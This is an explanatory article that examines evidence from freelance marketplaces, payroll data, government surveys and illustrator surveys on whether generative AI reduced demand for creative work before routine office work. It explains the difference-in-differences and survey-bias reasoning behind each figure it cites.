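Sales of books and pictures show what buyers accept, but online freelance marketplaces show more directly whether clients still pay people to do the work. On Upwork, one of the largest, a client describes a task, freelancers bid on it, and the client hires one. The jobs range from data entry and bookkeeping to illustration and software, so the site records demand for both creative and routine work.

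Changes in demand appear early on freelance marketplaces because a client can cut back by not posting the next job, without dismissing anyone. "There is little friction in this marketplace," Xiang Hui of Washington University in St. Louis said in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023). A freelance contract may cover only one task, such as writing a product page, so a model that can write the page can do the whole job. Every posting and contract has a date, so researchers can compare the months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

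### Separating AI from a bad year

Counting jobs before and after ChatGPT isn't enough, because demand for remote freelancers rose during the pandemic and fell back afterwards. As in the stock-image study, difference-in-differences deals with this by using a comparison group, here similar work that AI supposedly can't do. Suppose clients of an imaginary site post these numbers of jobs a month:

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
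|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| Data entry | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |

Data entry lost 100 jobs in the same slump, so the method attributes only the other 200 lost writing jobs to ChatGPT:

$$(700-1{,}000)-(900-1{,}000)=-200.$$

The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that writing would also have lost 100 jobs without ChatGPT. Researchers check whether job numbers for the two kinds of work rose and fell together in earlier months, and if they did, the assumption is more believable, though still not proven.

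The method also works only if ChatGPT did not affect data-entry jobs. If ChatGPT caused 60 of the 100 lost data-entry jobs, the slump eliminated only 40 jobs in each group and ChatGPT eliminated 260 writing jobs, so the estimate understates ChatGPT's effect. If an unrelated boom had raised data entry to 1,200 jobs, the estimate would be −500, which greatly overstates the effect.

The result is always a difference between two groups, so it depends heavily on which jobs the researchers put in the comparison group. In the example, writing lost 200 more jobs than data entry, which helps show which kind of work is automated first.

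### Writers and illustrators after 2022

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, applied this method to about 80,000 Upwork freelancers. They compared writers, proofreaders and copy editors with freelancers in less affected occupations from January 2022 to April 2023. Their regression is

$$Y_{it}=\beta\,(\text{Post}_t\times T_i)+\gamma X_{it}+\alpha_i+\delta_t+\varepsilon_{it},$$

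where $Y_{it}$ is the number of jobs freelancer $i$ started in month $t$, or the freelancer's earnings. $T_i$ is 1 for writers and 0 for the comparison group, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after ChatGPT's release. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs lasting differences between freelancers, $\delta_t$ absorbs whatever affected everyone that month, and $X_{it}$ covers past ratings, jobs and income. What remains, apart from the random error $\varepsilon_{it}$, is $\beta$, the difference-in-differences estimate.

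Writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their earnings by 5.2 percent relative to the comparison group. Hui and colleagues also studied freelancers in design, image editing and art after two image generators came out in 2022, DALL-E 2 in April and Midjourney in July. These freelancers' jobs fell by 2.1 percent and their earnings by 5.2 percent. Such similar results for different people at a different time make a coincidence less likely.

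The 2 percent figure probably understates the loss. By the researchers' own reckoning, the chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by about 10 percent, and writers who did find work took 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together these imply a fall of about 14 percent:

$$1-(0.90\times 0.953)\approx 0.14.$$

The headline figure is lower because the regression uses a logarithm-like scale. Changes on that scale match percentages only when the numbers are well above zero, but the freelancers in the sample started no job in 82 percent of months. The earnings figure has the same problem and is also less certain, because without the control variables it shrinks to 3.5 percent and could be due to chance. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size.

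The researchers' best-known finding is that good freelancers lost more than mediocre ones. They write in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that the harm was especially pronounced among experienced freelancers with higher-priced, higher-quality services, but in the paper itself they call this evidence only "suggestive". Freelancers with higher past earnings lost more in both writing and image work. But the number of past jobs, the most direct measure of experience, made no reliable difference in either field. Upwork's "Top Rated" badge was associated with larger losses for writers, but not reliably for image workers. At minimum, skill doesn't seem to have protected freelancers, which counts against the idea that established freelancers gain when a machine takes over the easier tasks.

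The Brookings article also lists administrative services, data entry and video editing as categories where the researchers expected little or no direct effect. So the writers lost work relative to a group that included clerical freelancers. However, the study doesn't measure data entry separately, so it doesn't show whether that expectation was right for data entry. Proofreading isn't very creative either, since a proofreader's success depends on finding errors.

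### When the comparison group does office work

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu's *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025) gives a better test of whether creative work is automated before routine cognitive work. It covers 1.4 million postings on a major freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. After ChatGPT's release, postings for "automation-prone" work fell by 21 percent relative to "manual-intensive" work. Postings fell by 30 percent for writing, 21 percent for software and web development, and 10 percent for engineering. After the image generators came out, postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17 percent.

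The label "manual-intensive" is misleading, because the group consisted of data and office management, video services and audio services rather than physical labor. Clients therefore cut back on writers, programmers and designers more than on a group that included much of the clerical work, which is the opposite of what the older forecasts implied.

The group also contains a lot of creative work, though, which may have inflated the result. In early 2024 the job-data site Bloomberry counted Upwork postings since November 2022 and found that video editing had grown by 39 percent and graphic design by 8 percent. Measured against video alone, design would have fallen by 22 percent:

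$$\frac{1.08}{1.39}-1\approx-0.22.$$

Yet clients were posting more design jobs than before. Bloomberry's platform and dates may not match those of Demirci and colleagues, so this doesn't account for the 17 percent relative fall they found. But demand can grow even as it falls relative to a comparison group, and that group may have held up because of its video editors rather than its clerks.

The result for programmers is easier to interpret. Coding postings fell at least as much as design postings relative to the same comparison group, contrary to Appenzeller and colleagues' prediction. Models apparently reduced demand for small programming jobs without being able to write a complete program.

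### New work for different people

Teutloff et al. (2025) divided freelance postings more finely, into 116 groups of skills. They had the language model GPT-4o label each group as replaceable by language models, complementary to them, or unaffected. Complementary skills, such as building a chatbot for a company's website, become more useful alongside AI.

Demand for replaceable skills, including writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent relative to the earlier trend. The fall was sharpest for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled, although clients wanted fewer beginners even in complementary work. A language model classified the skills, so the classification partly reflects what such models are thought to be good at, but the fall in demand was observed separately.

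Estimates of the growth in AI-related work vary widely. Bloomberry counted a 2,000 percent rise in chatbot jobs on Upwork and a slight fall in machine-learning jobs. Chatbot work started from almost nothing, so that rise may not amount to many jobs. In Demirci and colleagues' data, only 903 postings asked for ChatGPT skills, fewer than one in a thousand.

Displaced writers are also unlikely to have gotten most of this work. *The Invisible Hand* (2025), a study of Freelancer.com, sorted postings that mentioned ChatGPT or related models. About 49 percent were for software with ChatGPT built in, and 27 percent were for content of the kind people used to produce. A copywriter could apply for the content jobs, but most of the software jobs needed a programmer. Total demand on a platform can therefore recover while the people who lost work remain without it.

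### Cheaper freelancers and weaker reputations

Most of the studies so far end in 2023 or soon after. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each line of work by the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80.

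After ChatGPT's release, contracts for translation, the most exposed type of work, fell by 7.0 percent relative to contracts for work with no exposure. The gap was 9.6 percent in the final year of the data, so the early losses were not temporary.

Siddiq and Zhang mainly wanted to know whether clients now choose freelancers differently. They predicted each person's contracts from four parts of the profile: self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate. They then used Shapley values to divide each prediction among the four parts. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that part is added to each possible combination of the others. Suppose the average freelancer gets 2 contracts, and for one freelancer the model predicts 2.4 from hourly rate alone, 3 from reputation alone and 3.2 from both. Hourly rate adds 0.4 on its own and 0.2 after reputation, so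 its Shapley value is 0.3. Reputation adds 1 on its own and 0.8 after hourly rate, so its value is 0.9. The two values add up to 1.2, the number of contracts predicted above the average.

By this measure, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8 percent in the most exposed work, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent. Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as commoditisation, meaning clients increasingly treat freelancers as interchangeable and choose by price.

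Falling demand for translation is a simpler explanation for much of the fall. The model has no separate variable for occupation, but a translator's self-description, job history and past contracts all contain the word "translator". When demand drops, the model learns to predict fewer contracts from that word, so all three parts contribute less to the prediction. The hourly rate doesn't identify anyone as a translator, so its contribution wouldn't fall for this reason. The pattern would look similar even if clients cared about credentials as much as before.

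Two further tests are more convincing. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong profiles got more contracts than those with weak ones. In the final year, this gap had narrowed by about 10 percent more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work. Demand had also moved towards cheaper freelancers, by about 8 percent. This shift was too small to distinguish from chance over the whole period since ChatGPT, so it seems to be recent. We would expect clients to behave this way if they think a cheap translator with a language model is nearly as good as an expensive one. Frey and Osborne expected the same when they compared generative AI to Uber.

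Siddiq and Zhang included only people whose profiles were still visible in March 2026. Translators who had closed their accounts aren't in the data, so the true loss is probably larger. The study is also a poor guide to illustration, because its scores measure exposure to language models, not image generators. Accounting is a quarter as exposed as translation, so their straight-line estimate implies a fall of roughly 2 percent, but they didn't measure accounting separately.

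### Small jobs and beginners

If machines take over single tasks before whole commissions, the cheapest jobs should disappear first. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) collects figures from several platforms that show this happening. Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was clearly hurting business in contracts of \$500 or less. At Fiverr, a platform known for small fixed-price services, active buyers fell by 21.9 percent in the year to mid-2026, but the number of clients completing projects above \$1,000 rose by 13 percent.

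Beginners have lost the most. The data firm Vollna found that entry-level jobs made up nearly 15 percent of Upwork postings in 2024 and less than 9 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell 29.3 percent, from 106,485 to 75,268, while all postings fell 19.1 percent. Clients choose the "entry-level" label themselves, so some may now want more experience for the same job, but that still leaves beginners with fewer openings.

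Clients are posting fewer jobs for beginners, which is evidence against the view that AI merely makes skilled work easier to enter. Many clients may be doing the easy jobs themselves with a chatbot, as the small-business owner in OpenAI's example did. Among postings for IT and networking work that involves AI, about 4 percent are for beginners and nearly 47 percent are for experts.

The loss of entry-level work is compatible with Hui and colleagues' evidence that successful freelancers suffered most, because Hui and colleagues compared people already on the platform, while Vollna counted jobs by the experience clients wanted. A well-rated writer can lose small commissions that a beginner would also have wanted. Vollna also found that the typical top hourly budget for expert jobs in writing, design and marketing fell by about \$5 between 2024 and 2025.

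AI also creates small jobs repairing its own output. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, relays a Guardian report on the growth in such listings, along with freelancers' complaints that clients offer too little for the work. According to Upwork's figures in the Huxiu article, demand for people to fix AI work is about eight times its 2023 level in both software and design. In one of the article's examples, a children's book author generates the illustrations with AI, then hires an illustrator only to make them consistent and prepare them for printing.

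### Two companies with an interest in the answer

OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study of freelance demand on 10 November 2026. Both have a commercial interest in its conclusions. OpenAI sells tools that may replace freelancers, and Upwork needs clients to keep hiring them. The companies are also partners, and since April 2026 people have been able to search for Upwork freelancers within ChatGPT, according to The Letter Two's *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (2026).

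Chin and Richmond report that demand is shifting as AI use grows, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) compares AI-related postings with others in the same line of work and the same month. The AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52 percent higher, and their hourly contracts involved about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, but the hourly rates clients offered were only 1.5 percent higher. The larger budgets therefore seem to pay mostly for more work, though the fixed-price and hourly figures come from different contracts.

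Upwork says in its own publicity, *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace*, that freelancers doing AI-related work earn over 40 percent more per hour than others. That comparison sets AI developers against everyone else on the site, including typists. When the joint study compared like with like, nearly all of the premium disappeared, although posted rates and actual earnings aren't quite the same thing.

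Upwork has consistently described the losses as minor, calling substitution "real, but limited and transitional". Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported from Upwork's data that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work while creating demand for AI-related jobs. Less than a year later, Upwork's managers explained to investors why small contracts had suffered. The company had correctly identified the most vulnerable jobs but underestimated their share of the market.

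Clients are buying more of some kinds of work on Upwork, but freelancers have to do more of it to earn the same amount. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent, but average revenue per contract fell by 13 percent, so total revenue from them grew by about 65 percent. In what Upwork calls AI-enhanced professional services, the volume of work rose by 72 percent and revenue by 22 percent, so revenue per unit of work fell by about 29 percent.

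The marketing consultant Marcus Grimm, whom Upwork presents as a success, shows how this can still work out well. With AI, Grimm went from four clients at ten hours a week each to eight at five hours each, and charged some of the new ones 20 percent more. He still works 40 hours a week in total, and someone else may have lost the four clients he gained.

### What a missing posting can mean

Many job postings never lead to a contract, so a fall in postings can exaggerate lost income, especially if clients have stopped posting vague jobs that nobody would have accepted. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining automation-prone jobs were more complex and paid better, though more freelancers competed for each one.

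Different measures can move in opposite directions. Vollna found that writing postings on Upwork fell by 32 percent in 2025, but TechIntelPro, summarising Upwork's report from that August, says that content writing grew by 15 percent, "driven by high-value work". If Upwork measured spending and both figures covered the same jobs, average spending per job would have had to rise by 69 percent, since $1.15/0.68\approx1.69$. That is a large rise for one year, so it is more likely that content writing did better than other kinds of writing, or that the figures cover different months.

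Clients may also have left a platform without using AI instead. They can hire a favourite freelancer directly, move to another site or cut their marketing budget. Hui and colleagues cite evidence that few people use several platforms at once, and that online and offline hiring don't easily replace each other, but that evidence dates from 2017, before most people had heard of generative models. In 2025, 11 of the 12 categories that Vollna tracks fell, probably partly because of something that affected them all, such as a weak economy or clients leaving Upwork.

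The pandemic is a smaller problem for the careful studies than for simple counts, because difference-in-differences removes the effect of a slump that hits every kind of freelance work equally. Hui and colleagues also compared freelancers with themselves in the same months a year earlier and got similar results, which rules out seasonal patterns. Neither method would account for a slump that hit writing harder than other work, for example because companies had ordered too many blog posts during the lockdowns.

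More competition can also reduce a freelancer's income even if demand stays the same. In a survey of 2,400 skilled American knowledge workers, Upwork (2026) found that the share who freelance had risen from 28 to 38 percent in a year. If that is even roughly right, many more people are competing for the same jobs.

Finally, the average freelancer in Hui and colleagues' writing study earned only about \$181 a month on Upwork. This must have been a side income for most of them, so a large percentage fall on these platforms is weak evidence about salaried jobs.

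### Which work fell first

The table shows how postings changed in each kind of work. The first and third columns are simple counts, so they include the slump. The middle column shows changes relative to the group containing office, video and audio work.

| Work | Upwork postings, Nov 2022 to Feb 2024 (Bloomberry) | Relative to comparison group, to July 2023 (Demirci and colleagues) | Upwork postings in 2025 (Vollna, in Huxiu) |
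|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | −33% | −30% | −32% |
| Translation | −19% | – | −20% |
| Graphic design | +8% | −17%, with 3D modelling | – |
| Video editing | +39% | In comparison group | – |
| Coding | – | −21% | −27%, IT and networking |
| Customer service | −16% | – | – |
| Data entry | – | In comparison group | – |

Demand for writing fell the most on every measure. It fell twice as far as demand for customer service in Bloomberry's count, and further than demand for a group of jobs that included data entry in Demirci and colleagues' study. For writers, then, it is largely correct that creative work was automated before routine work, because clients who buy one task at a time cut back on writing before they cut back on much routine office work.

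In Bloomberry's count of Upwork postings, customer service fell while design and video rose, so a routine job declined before illustration and video editing did. Postings for translation, which has to be accurate as well as readable, fell by more than those for customer service. This pattern matches the strength of the models of the time in text. The tests of freelance projects showed the same difference between text and multimedia.

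By 2025 the gap between writing and technical work had almost closed. IT and networking postings fell by 27 percent that year. Relative to them, writing postings fell by only about 7 percent, and translation postings did better.

The studies' starting date also biases the comparison towards finding that creative work is automated first. They begin shortly before the release of DALL-E 2 or ChatGPT, after rule-based software had spent decades taking over the easiest clerical tasks. The data entry that clients still posted in 2022 was probably the harder work that remained, such as copying figures from scanned forms that no program could read reliably. Product descriptions, however, were among the easiest jobs for a language model, and until then people had written almost all of them.

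## What payrolls, official statistics and surveys of creators show

Payrolls respond to AI more slowly than freelance marketplaces do, because an employer who needs less work done has to dismiss someone or leave a post empty. But unlike freelance platforms, payrolls cover most office workers. Payrolls are less complete for artists, many of whom are self-employed.

### Two hundred thousand creative jobs

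Politano (2026) calculated in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that US creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Only the 2001 and 2008 recessions brought losses of similar speed and length, and there is no general recession now. Film, television and sound recording lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of the sector's total. Publishing lost more than 70,000.

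Politano, who writes an economics newsletter, doesn't claim to know how many of these jobs AI took. Media companies say little about their use of AI, partly to protect their copyrights. Politano writes that "perhaps the clearest evidence" is that every kind of digital art is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is still growing.

This is an informal version of difference-in-differences, with in-person entertainment as the comparison group. It works only if the two sectors would have grown at similar rates without AI, which is doubtful. The pandemic closed theatres and concert halls while people at home watched more television, so in 2022 venues were still hiring people back and studios were coming off a boom. Politano's history of the music business also suggests an older cause. After the file-sharing service Napster made recordings free around 2000, musicians came to treat them as advertising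 for concerts, and money was moving from recordings to live performance two decades before people could generate songs with AI.

### Strikes, streaming and print

The largest job losses are in film, where the link to AI is weakest. Hollywood's writers were on strike from May to September 2023 and its actors from July to November. Official job counts leave out strikers who earn nothing during the pay period, so the strikes explain a sharp drop that year, but they don't directly explain why employment was even lower in the summer of 2026, long after they ended.

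Cutbacks in streaming explain more. In 2022 streaming companies were still spending heavily on new series to win subscribers, but they later ordered fewer, so any count that starts in 2022 starts near a peak. Politano also cites mergers between studios, production moving abroad and competition from social media. When a studio films in Budapest instead of Los Angeles, American jobs are lost without being automated. Film employment figures from other countries would help separate the effect of moving production from that of AI, because automation should reduce jobs in Budapest too.

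The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. Politano dates the worst of the film job losses to the last three years, but video generators could not produce much usable footage in 2023, and OpenAI's Sora app appeared only in September 2025. AI is a more plausible cause of the recent acceleration in job losses than of the losses in the first two years. It may also contribute indirectly, since films and television shows are losing viewers to videos that people increasingly make with AI.

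Publishing is harder to judge because, although language models were good at short prose by 2023, newspapers and magazines had already been cutting jobs for decades. Politano describes some of the recent losses as a continuation of that trend. Only losses beyond the trend could be due to AI, and the total of 70,000 doesn't show how many of those there were.

Film and publishing account for about 170,000 of the 200,000 jobs, which leaves roughly 30,000 for all other fields, including broadcasting, streaming and graphic design. Politano calls the downturn in those three fields unusual after several quiet years. Graphic design offers the strongest evidence here that AI caused job losses, because image generators already made finished pictures and the field had no strike or long decline to explain its losses. But graphic design is only part of the remaining 30,000, so this evidence supports a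 much smaller claim than the headline figure suggests.

### What an industry count leaves out

Industry counts group workers by what their employer sells, while occupation counts group them by the work they do. An industry count of creative jobs therefore includes a film studio's bookkeeper but leaves out a bank's graphic designer. It would show 100 lost creative jobs if a studio dismissed 60 camera operators and 40 payroll clerks, but none if ten banks each dismissed a designer.

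Neither kind of employer count includes the self-employed, so the occupational figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics miss most fine artists. The statistics would record a lost job if a magazine dismissed its staff illustrator and then commissioned the same person as a freelancer, but they would not record the magazine later replacing that freelancer with an image generator.

The Bureau's employer survey is also slow to show change. Its estimates for May 2025 use six rounds of responses, the earliest from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. If an occupation's share of the workforce fell steadily by 10 percent over that period, the six rounds would record falls of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent, which average 5 percent, half the true decline. The Bureau's model is more complicated than a plain average, and it updates each employer's staff total, but its estimates of which jobs those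 staff do still lag.

Mixing sources can be even more misleading. Autor and Thompson counted 1.11 million bookkeeping clerks in 2018, and the Bureau counted 1.37 million in 2025. The second figure is nearly a quarter higher, but the difference is much more likely to reflect different counting methods than growth in the occupation.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence about employees comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that were in the data for the whole period from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could speed up each task.

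From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore lower by

$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 19\%.$$

Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13 percent, using data to July 2025, and 16 percent, using data to September. Those figures came from regressions that controlled for changes affecting a whole firm. The new measure only compares growth rates, and on that measure the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025. It has therefore widened by four percentage points since then, rather than the six you would get by comparing the latest figure with the earlier 13 percent.

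The simpler measure is easier to follow, but it doesn't control for problems at particular firms that happen to employ many young people in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the estimates that do control for such problems now depend more on the choice of specification.

Software development and customer support are the best-known examples of the decline, but it is nearly as large when programmers are excluded. In the full sample, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 19.3 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The relative fall is 19.0 points without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms.

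How people use AI in a job seems to matter more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate requests that hand a task to Claude from those that ask for help with it. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by 9.8 percentage points less in jobs where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher. Requests for help had no reliable effect on employment in that age group. The jobs with the most handed-over tasks included accountants, receptionists and, in later data, customer service representatives, which looks more like the automation of office work than of art.

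Employers mostly made this adjustment by hiring fewer people. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them, and base pay hardly changed. These findings don't match the influx of cheaper beginners that Frey and Osborne expected among writers and designers. But pay can take years to adjust, and the data leave out bonuses and freelance fees.

### Education, the pandemic and the choice of firms

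Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these facts as descriptive, not as estimates of AI's effect. The biggest difficulty is education, because in every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35 percent of workers have a college degree. Comparing exposed jobs with unexposed ones therefore largely means comparing office work with manual work. Controlling for the share of graduates halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 to 9 points. The smaller figure is too low if AI is particularly good at what colleges teach, but closer to the truth if something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates.

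A return to normal after the pandemic explains only part of the fall in young people's employment in the most exposed jobs. Their employment in these jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office staff could work from home. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain and were complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. A return to normal would have ended there, so it can't explain the other 17 points, which took relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

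The firms in the sample are also larger than average, and manufacturers and wholesalers are overrepresented. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. The two sources are much closer for professional, information and financial services, where the gaps are 21.3 and 23.1 points. Since the information sector includes publishers and film companies, the payroll figures may be a better guide to white-collar and media jobs than to the whole economy.

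### Designers and clerks side by side

The ideal test of the claim would compare illustrators, writers and musicians with data entry keyers, bookkeepers and programmers, before and after 2022. The payroll study allows a rough version of this comparison. Graphic designers, art directors and industrial designers are in the second most exposed fifth of occupations, while customer service representatives, bookkeeping clerks and programmers are in the most exposed fifth. The table shows how employment in each group changed relative to the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. It includes only firms in the data since 2018, so its figures are slightly smaller than those for the full sample.

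| Age | Fifth that includes graphic designers (points) | Fifth that includes clerks and programmers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −14.5 | −17.9 |
| 26–30 | −6.4 | −4.8 |
| 35–40 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 50 and over | +1.5 | −0.9 |

Among the youngest workers, the group that includes clerks did 3.4 points worse than the group that includes designers, a difference that could be due to chance. Adjusting for education reduces the falls to 9.1 points for the clerks' group and 6.5 for the designers' group. These figures are not evidence that employers cut designers before clerks, and they weakly suggest the reverse.

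This data is weak evidence about designers, though. Graphic designers are the 24th largest occupation in their group, behind sales managers, financial analysts and lawyers, so the group average could fall by 14.5 points even if design jobs grew. Writers, musicians and data entry keyers aren't among the fifty largest occupations in any of the five groups. Few musicians would appear in the data anyway, because it covers only full-time employees.

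The exposure scores also concern language models, but the obvious threat to illustrators is image generators. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other measures of exposure, including one based on image generation. On every measure, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth of jobs. This suggests that their result doesn't depend on one way of scoring jobs, but the analysis still doesn't isolate illustrators.

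Employment in the two kinds of work also followed different trends before 2022. The number of bookkeepers fell by about 1 percent a year between 1980 and 2018, so a 4 percent fall in the four years after 2022 would only continue that trend. Graphic design employment had been stable, according to Politano, so the same fall there would be a change. If both fields lost the same share of jobs after 2022, generative AI would be a better explanation for the designers' losses than for the bookkeepers'. But most of the bookkeepers' losses would still have come earlier, because of older software.

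### Surveys that find less

None of this evidence shows AI reducing total employment. Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, had earlier tracked exposed jobs in US survey data and found no widespread decline. The two findings are compatible because young workers are a small group. The shortfall in exposed jobs equals about 12 percent of all jobs held by people aged 22 to 25 in 2022, and that age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. The gap is therefore at most 1.2 percent of total employment, which a general survey could easily miss.

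*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), by Dominski and Lee, found a similar pattern in the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. Total employment in exposed occupations was stable, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent. Unemployment among young people from these occupations did not rise. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it would count a dismissed copywriter as an unemployed writer but would not count a graduate who never found a writing job as a writer. Dominski and Lee conclude that fewer young people entered these occupations, which matches the fall in hiring in the payroll data.

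*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the same survey up to September 2026. The table shows how employment changed between January–October 2022 and July 2025–September 2026, in log points, which are close to percentages for changes this small.

| | Aged 22–25 | Aged 30–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed occupations | +0.2 | +8.6 |
| Other occupations | +7.9 | +3.6 |

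Meng and Chen calculate a triple difference. They compare exposed with other occupations among the young, do the same for older workers, and subtract:

$$(0.2-7.9)-(8.6-3.6)=-12.7.$$

The number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed, even though the gap looks like a large loss for them. About three fifths of the gap arises because young people's employment grew in other occupations, and the rest because older workers gained more in exposed ones. A "relative decline" in such studies doesn't necessarily mean that any occupation shrank.

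The result is also sensitive to the weighting and the period covered. When Meng and Chen give every combination of occupation and state equal weight, the gap shrinks to 2 points and could be due to chance. Their main measure shows a gap of less than 2 points up to June 2025, so nearly all of the effect in this survey is recent.

They found a firmer result when they compared industries instead of occupations, using government data that employers report. Young workers in exposed industries fell behind by 17.8 log points by the end of 2025. But the same industries had shown gaps of 16.8 points after the 2001 recession and 19.3 after the 2008 recession, before generative models existed. Slower hiring hurts young people in particular because fewer of them already have jobs. The recent gap, however, opened without a recession, and older workers' employment in exposed industries did not fall. AI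 may therefore be a cause, but a gap of this size is not enough to show that it is.

### Employers that adopted AI

Exposure scores show which jobs AI could affect, but not which employers use it. If AI is hurting young workers, they should do worse at workplaces that adopted it than at similar ones that did not. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested this in Denmark and, as Meng and Chen report, found no early-career decline specific to workplaces that adopted AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that studies linking surveys of AI use to official registers have found limited immediate effects on pay or employment.

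American and British evidence is less reassuring. Meng and Chen cite a US study in which firms that adopted AI slowed junior hiring, though in another, firms that adopted the programming assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a British study in which highly exposed firms slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. Comparing adopters with other firms can mislead, because a growing firm may be more likely both to buy new software and to hire. Denmark may also be behind the other two countries, or its employers may respond differently to the same tools.

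Employers can also change a job without cutting it. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* analysed a sample of 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and scored the tasks in each. From the third quarter of 2023, the average advertised job became less exposed to AI. About 52 percent of that decline came from employers advertising relatively fewer exposed jobs, and 39 percent came from employers rewriting the tasks within similar jobs. The rest came from the two changes together.

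A count of designers would miss changes in the work they do. A company that used to want someone to draw banner advertisements may now want someone to choose and correct generated ones, but the statistics record one graphic designer in both cases. This fits the view that machines take over tasks rather than occupations, although job postings describe what employers ask for, which isn't always what the new employee ends up doing.

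### What illustrators report

Official statistics provide the least information about freelance illustrators, so the main evidence comes from surveys. In a 2026 survey by the UK's Association of Illustrators, 46 percent of 549 respondents said they had lost work because a client used generative AI, up from 32 percent in 2025, according to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 新京报 about a report in The Bookseller. More than half said their income from illustration had fallen over the past year, and 22 percent said it had fallen by more than half.

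Illustrators chose whether to answer, and those who have lost work to AI have more reason to do so. If a share $q$ of all illustrators has lost work, and they are $k$ times as likely to respond as the rest, their share of the respondents is

$$\frac{kq}{kq+(1-q)}.$$

If affected illustrators were twice as likely as others to answer ($k=2$), a true share of 30 percent would produce the reported 46 percent. The same bias in 2025 would mean a true share of 19 percent, so the rise would be real but slightly smaller than reported. But if the bias grew as the subject became more heated, the true share might not have risen at all. If 32 percent of illustrators had lost work in both years and the 2025 respondents were typical, affected illustrators would have to be only 1.8 times as likely as others to answer in 2026 to produce 46 percent. The share would also rise from year to year, even if the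 yearly rate of losses did not, if respondents counted all the work they had ever lost.

The overall result also depends on the mix of respondents. Among those who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60 percent had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of the others. The overall figure of 46 percent implies that about 42 percent of respondents put themselves in such a group. If the true proportion among illustrators were a quarter, the same rates would put the overall share who had lost work at 42 percent.

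Respondents also had to judge why they lost the work. Clients who stop commissioning an illustrator rarely explain why, so the illustrator may blame AI for work lost to a budget cut, or may never learn that the client used a generated picture instead. Nobody knows which error is more common. The association warned against attributing all of illustrators' difficulties to AI, and pointed to the weak economy and years of tight creative budgets. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) lists "tighter budgets" alongside lost commissions among the survey's findings.

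Of the respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much money they had lost, more than half put it at £2,500 or more over the past year, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. These figures describe only part of the 46 percent, probably the worst-affected part, since someone who lost one small commission has less reason to add up the losses. The survey asked only illustrators, so it can't show whether they lost work before bookkeepers did.

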